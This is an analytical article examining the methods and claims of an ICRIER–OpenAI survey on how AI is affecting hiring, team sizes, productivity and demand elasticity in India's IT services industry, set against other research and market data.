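Early results from the largest employers are mixed. Business Standard reports that the top five added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025. Sharma says in the same article that layoffs now exceed replacement hiring among people with five to twelve years' experience in jobs such as manual testing and application maintenance. Many of these workers would count as mid-level, the only one of the three levels where more of ICRIER's respondents had reported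 growth than decline.

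## Are the jobs most exposed to AI really in greater demand?

Hiring fell at most of the firms, but respondents didn't think AI had affected all jobs equally. Mishra and colleagues gave them a list of 14 occupations, from software developers to clerks and secretaries. They asked respondents to rate each occupation's exposure to AI from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and to say how the "relative demand" for these workers had changed "due to the use of AI". Occupations with higher exposure ratings also tended to have stronger demand. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that AI mainly complements skilled technical workers.

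Respondents rated statisticians and mathematicians as the most exposed, with a mean of 3.86, followed by application developers at 3.39. Legal professionals (2.35) and human resources (HR) professionals (2.34) were rated lowest. The other ten occupations averaged between 2.75 and 3.32, so most of the differences are small. Software developers, who are at the centre of this debate, averaged 3.18, just above the middle of the scale.

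### How does the demand score work?

To sum up the demand answers in one number per occupation, Mishra and colleagues gave each answer a weight and took the average:

**demand score = 1.5 × share "increased a lot" + 0.5 × share "increased a little" − share "decreased"**

"Remained the same" counts as zero. The authors don't explain what they did with "don't know" answers.

The awkward weights come from the form, which offers two grades of increase but only one of decrease. An increase counts for 1 on average, the same as a decrease, but only if respondents split evenly between "a little" and "a lot". These hypothetical cases show what happens otherwise:

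| Decreased | Increased a little | Increased a lot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | +0.10 |
| 40% | 30% | 10% | −0.10 |
| 40% | 0% | 30% | +0.05 |

In the last row, the score is positive even though more firms report a decrease than an increase. So a positive score does not always mean that more firms reported rising than falling demand, contrary to the note under the study's chart. The chart's axis label also gives the scale as −1 to +1, although the score would reach 1.5 if every firm answered "increased a lot".

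The weights could also make the link with exposure look stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose that for each of two occupations 50% of firms report an increase and 20% a decrease. If 35% of firms report an increase of "a lot" for the first occupation and 15% for the second, the scores are 0.40 and 0.20. If respondents tended to choose "a lot" for technical jobs and "a little" for the others, the weights alone would steepen the line. Readers could easily check this by subtracting the share of decreases from the share of all increases, but the study publishes only the scores.

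A score, like the team-size averages, can't be converted into a growth rate. A score of 0.51 could mean, for example, that 40% of firms reported a large increase, 20% a small one and 19% a decrease.

### Rising demand at firms that are hiring less

Mishra and colleagues describe only HR and legal professionals as having negative scores. Taken literally, the scores mean that AI increased demand for nearly every kind of worker, yet 65% of the same respondents said it had reduced their firm's hiring. Even clerks and secretaries have a positive score, although respondents most often named data entry and clerical work when asked which roles the industry was phasing out.

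The word "relative" in the question may explain part of this. If a firm hired fewer people in every occupation but cut back least on developers, its manager could correctly answer that relative demand for developers had risen. But if everyone had read the question that way, respondents should have reported falling demand for many of the other occupations. Some may have had in mind how much their firm needed certain skills, whether or not it was hiring.

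So the scores are poor evidence that demand for any given occupation rose in absolute terms. The ranking is more useful because respondents presumably applied the same meaning of "demand" to software developers as to lawyers, whatever that meaning was.

### What does the line through the 14 occupations show?

Mishra and colleagues plotted each occupation's demand score against its mean exposure and fitted a straight line:

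**demand = 0.3183 × exposure − 0.7176**

An occupation rated one point more exposed has a demand score about 0.32 higher on average. The fitted line predicts a score of 0.51 for statisticians and mathematicians and 0.03 for HR professionals, whose actual score is below zero. Its R² is 0.51, so differences in exposure account for about half of the variation in demand scores across occupations.

With only 14 points, a pattern like this could be a coincidence. The authors report no test of that, but we calculated one from the R², which gives a t of about 3.6 and a p of about 0.004. If exposure and demand were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about four times in a thousand. The same calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly 0.12 to 0.51, so the direction of the relationship is much clearer than its size.

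That test treats the 14 occupations as independent pieces of evidence, which overstates how much evidence there is. Software developers, software analysts, application developers and web developers do overlapping work, and the same people rated all of them. HR professionals, legal professionals and statisticians are far from the rest on exposure, so they strongly influence the slope. Part of the pattern may be a gap between technical and non-technical jobs, but that can't explain all of it, because HR and legal work also rank below the other non-technical jobs on both exposure and demand.

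An appendix to the study gives a separate line for each firm size, measured by annual revenue. The last column shows the score each line predicts for an occupation with an exposure of 3, the middle of the scale.

| Firm size | Slope | R² | Predicted demand at exposure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 0.2856 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Small | 0.2569 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Medium | 0.4199 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Large | 0.2613 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

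The slope is positive in all four groups, which is reassuring because each line comes from different respondents. Medium-sized firms have the steepest line, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that these firms are better at using AI to augment their workers. But each slope has a standard error of about 0.1, so the differences between the slopes could easily be due to chance.

The last column matters more. Large firms report much weaker demand at the same level of exposure, and the line for these firms predicts falling demand for any occupation with an exposure rating below about 2.8. Weighting the answers by employment would probably make the demand scores much lower, though the line would still slope upwards.

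### Did respondents rate the right jobs as exposed?

The same person gave both ratings for each occupation. General enthusiasm about AI matters little here because it would raise the ratings for all 14 occupations, moving the whole line up without changing its slope.

A shared idea about particular jobs is a more serious problem, because it could change the slope of the line. The survey form doesn't define "exposure". Some respondents may have taken it to mean how much of an occupation's work AI can do, and others how much people in that occupation work with AI, including building it. For example, a manager at an IT firm that is expanding its machine learning work might rate statisticians as highly exposed because they build AI systems, and report rising demand for them for the same reason. The two questions would then measure almost the same thing, and the correlation would be weak evidence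 of what happens to people whose tasks AI can do.

One way to check is to replace the respondents' ratings with an independent measure based on descriptions of the work. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) built one in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* They took 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning, and used crowdsourced ratings of how closely each relates to what language models do. They averaged these ratings for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in it. Telemarketers scored highest, at 1.926, and carpenters scored −1.245.

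The table lists their scores beside the ICRIER ratings for the eight occupations whose means Mishra and colleagues give in their text. The matches are approximate.

| Occupation in the ICRIER survey | ICRIER mean (1 to 5) | Closest match in Felten and colleagues | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statisticians and mathematicians | 3.86 | Statisticians | 1.243 |
| Application developers | 3.39 | Software developers, applications | 0.882 |
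| Database designers and administrators | 3.32 | Database administrators | 0.996 |
| Software developers | 3.18 | Software developers, systems software | 1.166 |
| Software analysts | 3.18 | Computer systems analysts | 1.046 |
| Finance professionals | 2.75 | Financial analysts | 1.273 |
| Legal professionals | 2.35 | Lawyers | 1.454 |
| HR professionals | 2.34 | Human resources specialists | 1.557 |

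The two columns of scores rank the eight occupations in nearly opposite order, with a correlation of about −0.7 (our calculation). HR and legal work, the two occupations with falling demand in the ICRIER survey, are the most exposed on this measure. Someone using this measure could conclude from the same demand answers that AI was displacing the most exposed workers.

A second well-known measure is closer to the respondents' view. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues split occupations into tasks and asked human raters and the AI model GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. Their main measure counts a task fully if a chatbot alone is enough, and half if it would need additional software. GPT-4 rated all of mathematicians' tasks as fully exposed. In the human ratings, programming had the strongest positive association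 with exposure of all the skills tested. But legal work looks exposed here too, with GPT-4's ratings putting legal secretaries at 100% when tasks that need extra software count fully.

Such disagreement is normal in the field. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, then varied how they built the index. The biggest difference from the 2023 benchmark came from how much weight they gave tasks that AI could speed up only with software that doesn't exist yet. They argue that no data can settle that choice. Exposure shifted towards legal, financial and analytical work when they gave the models information about current AI and the workplace, or adjusted the index to match how people use the AI model Claude. ICRIER's respondents rated two of those three fields low.

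The respondents have some advantages over the researchers. All three measures rely on American descriptions of occupations, and LIRNEasia (2026), an Asian policy think tank, points out that the tasks within an occupation may differ in Asian and lower-income countries. Felten and colleagues' measure is based on general abilities and favours jobs that consist of talking and writing. It also dates from March 2023, so it probably understates how much AI can now do for a programmer. *GPTs are GPTs* warns that its raters may have misjudged occupations they didn't know, and that good ratings need people who understand the work. People at IT companies meet that standard for software development, though perhaps not for legal work.

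It is plausible, then, that developers in Indian IT are more exposed than lawyers and recruiters at the same companies. But that is the respondents' judgement, and other reasonable measures contradict it. The survey supports only the claim that demand is stronger for the jobs that people in IT firms *regard* as most exposed, which is narrower than the claim in the study's summary.

### Does AI cause the extra demand?

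Even if the correlation is sound and the respondents ranked the jobs correctly, it wouldn't follow that AI complements these jobs. Merola, Ernst and colleagues warn in *Workers’ exposure to AI*, a brief from the International Labour Organization, that exposure measures ignore how productivity gains can lower costs and expand demand. Mishra and colleagues were right to ask about demand separately, but it is difficult to connect the answers on exposure and demand.

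The ICRIER–OpenAI study raises the main objection in a footnote. Companies may be applying AI to the tasks "for which demand is rising most sharply", which would produce the same upward slope. For example, a firm that wins several large cloud contracts and can't find enough developers might recruit more and buy coding assistants to help those it has. Its developers would be highly exposed to AI and in greater demand, but the contracts would have created the demand. The survey's wording, "due to the use of AI", excludes such growth, but managers may not be able to leave it out of their answers.

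Other data suggest this is a real possibility. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) compares employment growth in nine broad occupational groups across several countries. Growth was faster in the more exposed groups in both periods studied, so a snapshot of either would show exposed jobs doing better, much as the ICRIER chart does. But from the earlier period to the later one, growth improved most in the least exposed third. The paper also reports that exposed occupations grew more slowly where an index of AI hiring was higher, though most versions of that estimate could be due to chance.

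The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites research by Baek and Lee, who found that occupations more exposed to AI had higher employment in South Korea. That makes the Indian result less surprising, but neither correlation shows which came first.

Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023) tried to address this problem in India, using service-sector job advertisements from 2016 onwards. Growing firms might want more of every kind of worker, so the researchers couldn't just compare employers that wanted AI skills with those that didn't. For the medium term, they instead used differences in how exposed establishments were to new AI inventions, which individual Indian employers do little to influence. They found that demand for AI skills reduced both advertisements for other jobs and the wages offered. The effect was strongest in highly skilled managerial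 and professional work, particularly complex analytical tasks. This is almost the opposite of what the ICRIER study infers. The data predate the spread of generative AI and cover much more than IT, so the findings don't refute the ICRIER study, but they show that the estimated effect can change direction when researchers separate causation from correlation.

The hiring slowdown could also explain HR's negative score at the low end of the line. Recruiting is a large part of what HR departments do, so a firm that halves its graduate intake needs fewer recruiters, however much or little of their work AI can do. HR is one of the three most influential points, and its negative score helps to tilt the line upwards.

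Mishra and colleagues could test their interpretation further without a new survey. They have up to 9,114 pairs of ratings, one for each respondent and occupation, but the chart reduces them to 14 averages. For one occupation, such as application developers, they could check whether the firms that rate it as more exposed also report more demand for it. This would rule out explanations based on differences between occupations, such as demand for developers rising everywhere for other reasons. It wouldn't fully settle whether exposure raises demand, since a firm short of developers might still buy more AI tools, and respondents' general enthusiasm would affect the results more.

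In the appendix, large firms report higher average exposure across occupations than other firms, but smaller increases in demand. Large firms differ from small ones in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that AI lowers demand. But if the upward slope across occupations counts as evidence that AI complements workers, the comparison between firms deserves some weight too.

### Who within an occupation is in demand?

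Even if AI increases demand for an occupation as a whole, it may not do so for everyone in it. Suppose a firm has 60 junior and 40 experienced developers. With AI tools, the experienced developers can do much of the routine coding that juniors used to do, so the firm cuts 12 junior posts and adds 15 experienced developers. It now has 103 developers, and its manager can truthfully report that demand has "increased a little", even though AI has complemented the experienced developers and substituted for a fifth of the juniors.

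Even if this objection is correct, the correlation holds, and AI could still have caused the extra demand. But the objection limits what a reader can conclude about any particular worker. It is also consistent with the shift from entry-level to mid-level staff that the same respondents reported.

Research on American workers gives some support to this concern. According to TechInformed, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, measured exposure in a working paper based partly on how people use Claude. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT, but they found tentative evidence that hiring into those occupations had slowed for workers aged 22 to 25. ICRIER's survey can't show whether the same is happening to Indian developers, because ICRIER asked about occupation and seniority in separate questions and never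 about junior developers.

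## Did AI let teams produce more, and did those teams shrink?

Besides occupations, Mishra and colleagues asked about business divisions, such as software development or finance. Respondents picked the divisions that AI affected most at their organisation from a list of ten. They reported, for those divisions only, how team size and output volume had changed "after the introduction of AI". The same question covered output quality, the team's scope, the time and cost per unit of work, and efforts to train staff. Respondents could grade each change as modest or significant.

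The last column gives the study's own grouping. A profit centre earns revenue from clients, and a cost centre supports the firm without earning revenue.

| Division | Respondents who named it | Authors' grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Software development and engineering | 72% | Profit centre, technical |
| IT infrastructure and cloud services | 48% | Profit centre, technical |
| Project and programme management | 37% | Profit centre, technical |
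| Human resources (HR) and talent management | 31% | Cost centre, non-technical |
| Sales and business development | 29% | Cost centre, non-technical |
| Finance and legal | 24% | Cost centre, non-technical |
| Client services and account management | 23% | Cost centre, non-technical |
| Quality assurance and testing | 12% | Cost centre, technical |
| Research and development (R&D) | 12% | Cost centre, technical |
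| Marketing and communications | 9% | Cost centre, non-technical |

The 651 respondents named 1,928 divisions, nearly three each. If every firm had all ten divisions, that would be about 30% of the total. The results therefore describe the divisions where managers thought AI had mattered most, and the survey has no data on output or team size in the others.

### How many teams produced more with fewer people?

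Mishra and colleagues infer changes in productivity (output per person) from answers about whether a team grew or shrank and whether it produced more or less. Whatever the amounts, output per person must have risen if the team shrank and produced more, and fallen if it grew and produced less.

| Change in the division | Divisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller team, more output | 731 | 38% |
| Larger team, less output | 208 | 11% |
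| Productivity unchanged | 446 | 23% |
| All others (by subtraction) | 543 | 28% |

The last row appears to hold the cases the authors call indeterminate, in which team size and output moved in the same direction. Output per person rises by 18% if a team grows by 10% and produces 30% more, but falls by 15% if the team grows by 30% and produces 10% more. The form's distinction between modest and significant changes could have settled some of these cases, but the published counts don't use it.

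The study counted gains in 731 divisions and declines in 208, which gives its headline ratio of 3.5 gains for every decline. The ratio leaves out the other 989 divisions, just over half of the total. Across all divisions, the share with gains exceeds the share with declines by 27 percentage points, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

It is odd, though, that 208 divisions grew and produced less after their firms adopted AI. Some may have hired people to install and learn the new tools before seeing any benefit. Others may reflect careless answers. Random answers would fall into this group and the opposite group of 731 about equally often, so if all 208 were careless, about as many of the 731 would be too, and the true number of gains would be about 520.

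It is also unclear how the study classifies a team that stayed the same size and produced more. That is a productivity gain, and probably a common one at firms that have slowed their hiring. The study's text limits the 731 to teams that shrank, but the press release, as carried by the Indian technology news site IT Voice, describes the same group as having "stable or reduced team sizes". If the study's text is right, the 38% leaves out some productivity gains.

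The ratio was 3.7 to 1 in software development and 7 to 1 in marketing. But only 57 respondents answered for marketing, so at most seven could have reported a decline. If the counts were 21 and 3, for example, one more decline would cut the ratio to about 5 to 1.

On costs, 591 divisions (31%) reported more output at lower cost. That is about twice as many as reported less output at higher cost, which implies roughly 300 divisions (15%) in the second group. The chart's axis is labeled only "cost", but the question was about cost per unit of work. A division that produces 50% more at a 20% lower unit cost, for example, would spend 20% more in total. So these answers suggest that work became cheaper to do, but they don't show that firms spent less.

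### Did a majority of firms gain?

According to the study's summary, "a majority of firms report significant productivity gains". Neither 38% nor 31% is a majority, and both are shares of divisions, not firms. If no respondent named more than three divisions, the 731 gains came from at least 244 of the 651 respondents (37%), and possibly from all of them. Most firms may well have had a gain in at least one division. ICRIER could check this by counting those firms, but it hasn't published a count.

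There are two other ways to reach a majority. One is to exclude the 543 unclassified divisions, which leaves gains in 53% of the rest. The other is to apply the much easier test in the productivity chart's title, which counts any division with a smaller team, more output or lower costs, even one that lost half its staff and half its output.

The word "significant" has no published support either, because the counts combine modest and significant changes. The summary mentions better quality and time savings, but the study gives no figures for either. The answers on time would be especially useful because time per unit of work is the most direct measure of productivity on the form and, unlike total output, doesn't rise just because a client orders more.

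Managers can also report larger productivity gains than their firms' results show. Baslandze and colleagues asked American financial executives how AI had changed output per worker, and how it had changed revenue and employment. The answers on revenue and employment implied a productivity gain of about 0.6% in 2025. The gains they reported directly were larger, close to the 1.8% that their forecasts implied for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think the benefits are real but slow to reach revenue, partly because staff are still spending time experimenting and learning, although optimism among the executives would produce the same gap.

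ICRIER's method has the advantage of combining separate answers about people and output instead of asking managers whether AI has made them more productive. But the answers about "volume of output" are still impressions, and the term is hard to define for an HR or legal team. The answers also don't show whether a gain was 0.6% or 60%.

AI may not have caused all of the gains, either. The question covers changes after AI arrived, when firms may still have been finding work for spare staff from the pandemic boom. For example, if one person resigned from a team of ten that only had enough work for eight, and the team then won a new contract, the remaining nine could produce more without any help from AI.

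### Did the most affected divisions shrink least?

To compare divisions, Mishra and colleagues scored each answer on team size from −2 (decreased significantly) to +2 (increased significantly) and averaged the scores for each division. They then plotted the averages against the percentage of respondents who had named the division, and fitted a line:

**average change in team size = 0.0051 × percentage naming the division − 0.497**

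The line gives −0.13 for software development, which 72% of respondents named, and −0.44 for a division that 12% named. So the divisions that respondents named most often tended to shrink least, which the authors call contrary to prevailing wisdom.

However, all ten averages are negative. The closest to zero is −0.15, so even software, where the line predicts −0.13, must have shrunk slightly on average. Yet when asked about occupations, the same respondents reported that AI had raised demand for software developers. Technical work did better than support work in both sets of answers, but it grew only in the answers about occupations.

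The line is also less certain than the one for occupations. Its R² is 0.35, which with ten points gives a t of about 2.1 and a p of about 0.07 (our calculation), narrowly missing the usual 5% significance threshold. The slope depends heavily on software, which is so far from the other divisions on the horizontal axis that it accounts for more than half of the variation there. The line also weights each division equally, although software has 466 answers and marketing has 57.

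An appendix repeats the analysis by firm size, measured by revenue. The last two columns give each line's prediction for a division that 72% or 12% of respondents named.

| Firm size | Slope | R² | Predicted change at 72% | Predicted change at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 0.0056 | 0.22 | −0.08 | −0.42 |
| Small | 0.0017 | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| Medium | 0.0041 | 0.32 | −0.18 | −0.43 |
| Large | 0.0093 | 0.36 | −0.21 | −0.77 |

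None of these slopes is statistically significant on its own. Mishra and colleagues stress that the pattern is strongest in large firms, where the slope is indeed steepest, but that is because the less affected teams there shrank so much. The most affected teams also did worse in large firms than in any other group, which matters because large firms employ most of the industry's workers.

A more basic problem is that the horizontal axis measures how many respondents put a division in their top three, not how strongly AI affected it. Almost any manager at an IT firm would think of software development, their core business. A manager might name marketing only if AI had changed it dramatically, for example by replacing half the team. Each division's team-size average includes only the firms that named it, so this difference in why managers name a division could by itself produce an upward slope.

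Suppose 72 of 100 firms name software, and 20 of those report a modestly smaller software team while 52 report no change. The average for software is −0.28. Suppose also that nine firms name marketing, and six of those report a modestly smaller marketing team while three report no change. The average for marketing is −0.67. Software appears to have done much better, even though more than three times as many firms cut their software teams.

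The averages also don't account for how many people work in each division. A firm with 900 developers and 20 marketing staff would lose 27 jobs by cutting developers by 3%, but only six by cutting marketing staff by 30%. The study's summary says that software-related divisions are "experiencing the smallest job losses", but its data show only that their average score fell least. These divisions could easily have lost the most jobs.

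### Were profit centres protected?

Mishra and colleagues explain the pattern by whether a division is a cost centre, such as payroll, or a profit centre, such as software development. A firm needs only so much payroll work, so if AI makes a ten-person payroll team 25% more productive, eight people can do all of it. If AI does the same for ten developers, the firm can sell the extra capacity, provided that it finds a client. They therefore expect firms to cut cost centres first while employment in profit centres stays roughly stable. They also expect growth later, depending on how strongly demand responds to lower prices.

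The study concludes that earning revenue protects a team from shrinking, and that technical work alone doesn't. Its best evidence is testing and R&D, which employ technical staff but count as cost centres in the study. Both had moderate declines in team size. The comparison is sensible, but it rests on two divisions with about 80 answers each. The study also has no example of a non-technical division that earns revenue, because it classes sales and client services as cost centres. And the three profit centres are the three divisions that respondents named most often, so the survey can't separate the effect of earning revenue from the selection problem above.

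The grouping doesn't fit every firm. Many IT services companies sell testing to clients, so their testers bring in revenue just as their developers do. An engineering and R&D firm may sell research. A GCC serves only its foreign parent, so none of its divisions, including software, earns money from outside clients. The form records what type of company the respondent works for, but not which of its divisions earn revenue. If the authors are right, testing teams should have held up better at companies that sell testing than at those that test only their own products. ICRIER could roughly check this by comparing IT services firms with software product firms.

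The American evidence is mixed. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that rated product development, or reaching and serving customers, as an important reason for investing in AI expected about 1 percentage point more productivity growth in 2026. Firms that rated cutting labour costs as important showed no clear difference. That supports the idea that AI is most useful where a firm can sell more. But computing jobs did not look especially safe when the same executives described which jobs AI would replace or enhance. They mentioned replacement about six times for every ten mentions of enhancement in computing jobs, compared with five in legal work, three in sales and about twenty in office and administrative support.

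### Is AI "labour-augmenting" here?

Mishra and colleagues conclude from the productivity results that the industry's restructuring is consistent with AI acting as a "labour-augmenting rather than a labour-displacing technology". But the most common gain they report is more output from fewer people, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

Economists use the term more narrowly. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define labour-augmenting technologies as those that make workers more effective at tasks they already do. An electric tool that lets an electrician strip cables faster is one example. An automating technology, such as a robot that installs the cables, takes over tasks that workers used to do. Both kinds raise output per worker, so a rise in productivity could come from either.

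The same goes for software. Suppose a team shrinks from ten people to eight and produces 20% more, so output per person rises by half. An AI assistant may have helped each developer write code faster, or AI may have taken over testing and the two people who left were the testers. The team would be among the 731 in either case. Acemoglu and colleagues add that most real technologies combine the two effects, which is probably true of AI coding tools.

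Even if AI were purely labour-augmenting, workers might not benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues write that such technologies are "not guaranteed to boost labor demand or earnings", because higher output can push down the price of the work. In their framework, only technologies that create new tasks requiring new expertise are unambiguously good for workers. ICRIER asked about changes in a team's scope, which might have roughly indicated new tasks, but the study doesn't report the answers.

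The same chapter also contains the claim that AI is "primarily displacing standardized, repetitive tasks". This is based on an open question about which roles are disappearing across the industry, in which manual testing and quality assurance received 105 mentions and entry-level programming 95. Respondents were describing their industry and not necessarily their own firms, so these answers are weaker evidence than the ones about team size. But they suggest that at least some technical work is being automated.

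The study's conclusion is easier to defend for software development than for the other divisions, because software teams seem to have shrunk only a little while many of them produced more. Across the affected divisions, the survey shows that firms often needed less labour per unit of output, but this does not establish whether the total number of jobs fell.

### Does a smaller team mean lost jobs?

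Mishra and colleagues refer to the declines in team size as "job losses" and "employment contractions", but a team can shrink without anyone losing a job. If a firm moves five of its 30 testers to a new group that builds AI tools for clients, their manager correctly reports a smaller testing team, but the firm's headcount is unchanged. The manager would give the same answer if the five had resigned and the firm hadn't replaced them, but the firm would then have five fewer jobs.

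The survey can't distinguish these cases because respondents described only the divisions they had named. If the five testers moved to a division outside the respondent's top three, the survey recorded only the team they left. A new AI group might not fit any of the ten divisions on the list. The team-size answers therefore probably overstate job losses somewhat.

However, redeployment can keep a firm's headcount steady only if other teams have room to grow, and 65% of the same respondents said that AI had reduced their firm's hiring. A firm that fills new posts with its own testers has fewer to offer outsiders, so new graduates may find fewer openings even when no employee loses a job.

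## Could growing demand make up for the labour AI saves?

A firm can redeploy its testers only if clients buy more of something else. Mishra and colleagues expect that they will, and their explanation of the survey results depends on it. They describe two opposing forces. The substitution effect is the fall in labour needed when fewer people can produce the same output. The income effect, which economists often call the scale effect, is the rise in labour needed when lower costs and prices lead customers to buy more. The authors think predictions of mass job losses consider only the substitution effect, and they expect the income effect to overtake it in three stages:

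| Stage | Demand | Staff in cost centres | Staff in profit centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | Constant | Fall | Constant |
| Medium run | Rises because prices fall | Constant | Rise |
| Long run | Rises further, with many new AI products | Rise | Rise |

The ICRIER–OpenAI study attributes this account to interviews with industry experts and to standard demand theory. Its survey doesn't test the account, because the questionnaire has nothing on prices, sales or orders, and the shrinking cost centres it recorded are relevant only to the first row. The stages also have no dates, so weak hiring would fit the short run in 2030 as well as in 2026.

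The first row also seems inconsistent. If demand is constant and developers become 25% more productive, four can do the work of five. One firm could keep all five busy by taking a contract from a rival, but then the rival would need fewer developers. Across the industry, profit centres can keep all their staff only if demand is already growing or if firms are paying people they don't need.

### How much would demand have to grow?

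The number of workers an industry needs is its output divided by output per worker. If output per worker rises by 25%, output must also rise by 25% to keep everyone employed. A 25% rise in output per worker is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts productivity gains from AI at 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces.

How much more clients buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the whole saving goes into lower prices, a 25% productivity gain cuts the price of a piece of work by 20%, and output grows by a factor of 1.25 to the power *e*. Dividing by the productivity gain gives the change in employment:

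**new employment ÷ old employment = 1.25^(e − 1)**

| Elasticity | Change in employment if all of the saving reaches prices | If half of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20% | −20% |
| 0.5 | −11% | −15% |
| 1 | 0 | −11% |
| 1.5 | +12% | −5% |
| 2 | +25% | 0 |

"Half" here means a price cut of 10.6%, because two successive cuts of that size lower the price by 20% in total. The break-even elasticity is then 2 instead of 1.

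Even a vendor that passes on all its savings may be closer to the last column. The 20% price cut assumes that wages are the only cost, but in the company accounts that Mishra and colleagues cite, wages were just under half of revenue in 2024–25. If productivity rises by 25% and other costs and profits stay the same, the price can fall by only about 10%, which puts the break-even elasticity slightly above 2. Paying for the AI tools would raise the break-even elasticity further.

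The formula also assumes that people do the extra work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says that cheaper work increases demand for an occupation only if customers respond strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for the people. It illustrates a failure of the second condition with translation software that replaces human translators at public events. Lower prices may then lead to far more translation without increasing the number of translators.

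A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) combines the two conditions by letting AI workers compete with people for jobs. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5, although the simple formula predicts more jobs at that level, and by only 0.7 points when it is 4. AI does about a third of the work in both cases, but people keep their jobs only when firms can grow enough to employ them alongside the AI workers. At the lower elasticity, reduced hiring accounts for 60% of the lost employment and layoffs for the rest. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that an elasticity just above 1 may not be enough to make up for the labour AI saves.

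### What happened in earlier industries?

Mishra and colleagues cite two economics papers for the claim that past technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) argues that automating some tasks tends to make people more valuable in the tasks that remain. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Work* (2018) is less optimistic, arguing that higher productivity usually offsets only part of the displacement and that the creation of new tasks for people has offset more. New tasks may not appear quickly enough, and displaced workers may lack the skills for them.

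James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) is more relevant to a single industry. He studied American cotton textiles, steel and car making, where employment grew for decades even as machines reduced the labour needed per unit. Employment later fell, although productivity was still rising. Bessen argues that demand became less elastic. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, so each fall in price brought many new purchases. Once they had enough, further price cuts sold little more cloth, so each productivity gain reduced employment.

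The textile industry's history therefore supports Mishra and colleagues in the nineteenth century and their critics in the twentieth. Much depends on whether demand for software today is more like demand for cloth in 1830 or in 1950. There is a fair case that it is more like 1830, since most companies have old systems they would replace if it cost less. The IT company Cognizant said in October that it had used AI to rebuild a logistics firm's transport platform at a net saving of 37%, according to Webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026), an article on research by the brokerage Systematix. With savings of that size, some projects that clients had shelved become worth doing.

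The historical argument is also weaker for an export industry. In earlier revolutions, jobs recovered partly because customers who saved money on one product spent it on others, which created work elsewhere in the economy. Most customers of Indian IT are abroad, so much of that spending would create jobs outside India. For example, an American bank that saves $10 million on its Indian vendor might spend it on branches in Ohio.

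### What are clients asking for?

*AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that some clients want price cuts of 25–30%, while others want more work for the same money. These requests correspond to two rows of the elasticity table. A client that wants the same work for less money has an elasticity of zero, so a 25% productivity gain removes a fifth of the jobs on its contract. A client that keeps its budget fixed and asks for more work has an elasticity of 1, and no jobs are at risk. Only clients that respond to lower prices by spending more create jobs.

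In the same article, the research firm Gartner says such mid-contract renegotiations are becoming more common but not yet widespread. Most involve large companies that can measure what AI has saved. Other clients can wait for renewal, when they now get savings of 25–40%, compared with discounts of 15–25% before AI, according to the brokerage Nomura. Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026), which reports those figures, adds that cuts have been deepest in application development, maintenance and infrastructure services. These are largely the profit centres that the study expects to grow.

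Some clients are using AI to move tasks in-house, executives told Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh (2026) for *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*. India doesn't always lose jobs as a result, because "in-house" may mean the client's own GCC in Hyderabad. Nomura also expects some companies to do the reverse and sell their GCCs to IT vendors over the next one to two years. The vendors' revenue would rise, but the same people would be doing the same work.

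### Is the volume of work growing faster than prices are falling?

Revenue at the largest companies is still growing, but slowly. The growth figures below compare July–September 2026 with the same months of 2025 and exclude the effect of exchange-rate changes (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*).

| Company | Revenue growth | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
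| TCS | 2.8% | 24% |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21% |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| Wipro | 0.6% | 16.5% |
| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Revenue is price times volume, so slow growth could mean that clients are buying little more work or that they are buying much more at lower prices. Estimates of AI's effect on prices help distinguish the two. Nomura expects AI-led price cuts to take 3–4% off the industry's revenue in FY27. The brokerage Kotak expects 3–3.5% a year until FY28, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *मुनाफे की जगह नुकसान* (2026). Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) gives a figure of 2–3% a year on the companies' core business.

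Median growth in the table is 2.6%. If price cuts reduced revenue by about 3.5%, the volume of work grew by roughly 6%. So demand is growing, and employment would grow too as long as output per worker rose by less than 6%. The small rise in the top five's headcount between April and September suggests that volume has grown about as fast as productivity so far.

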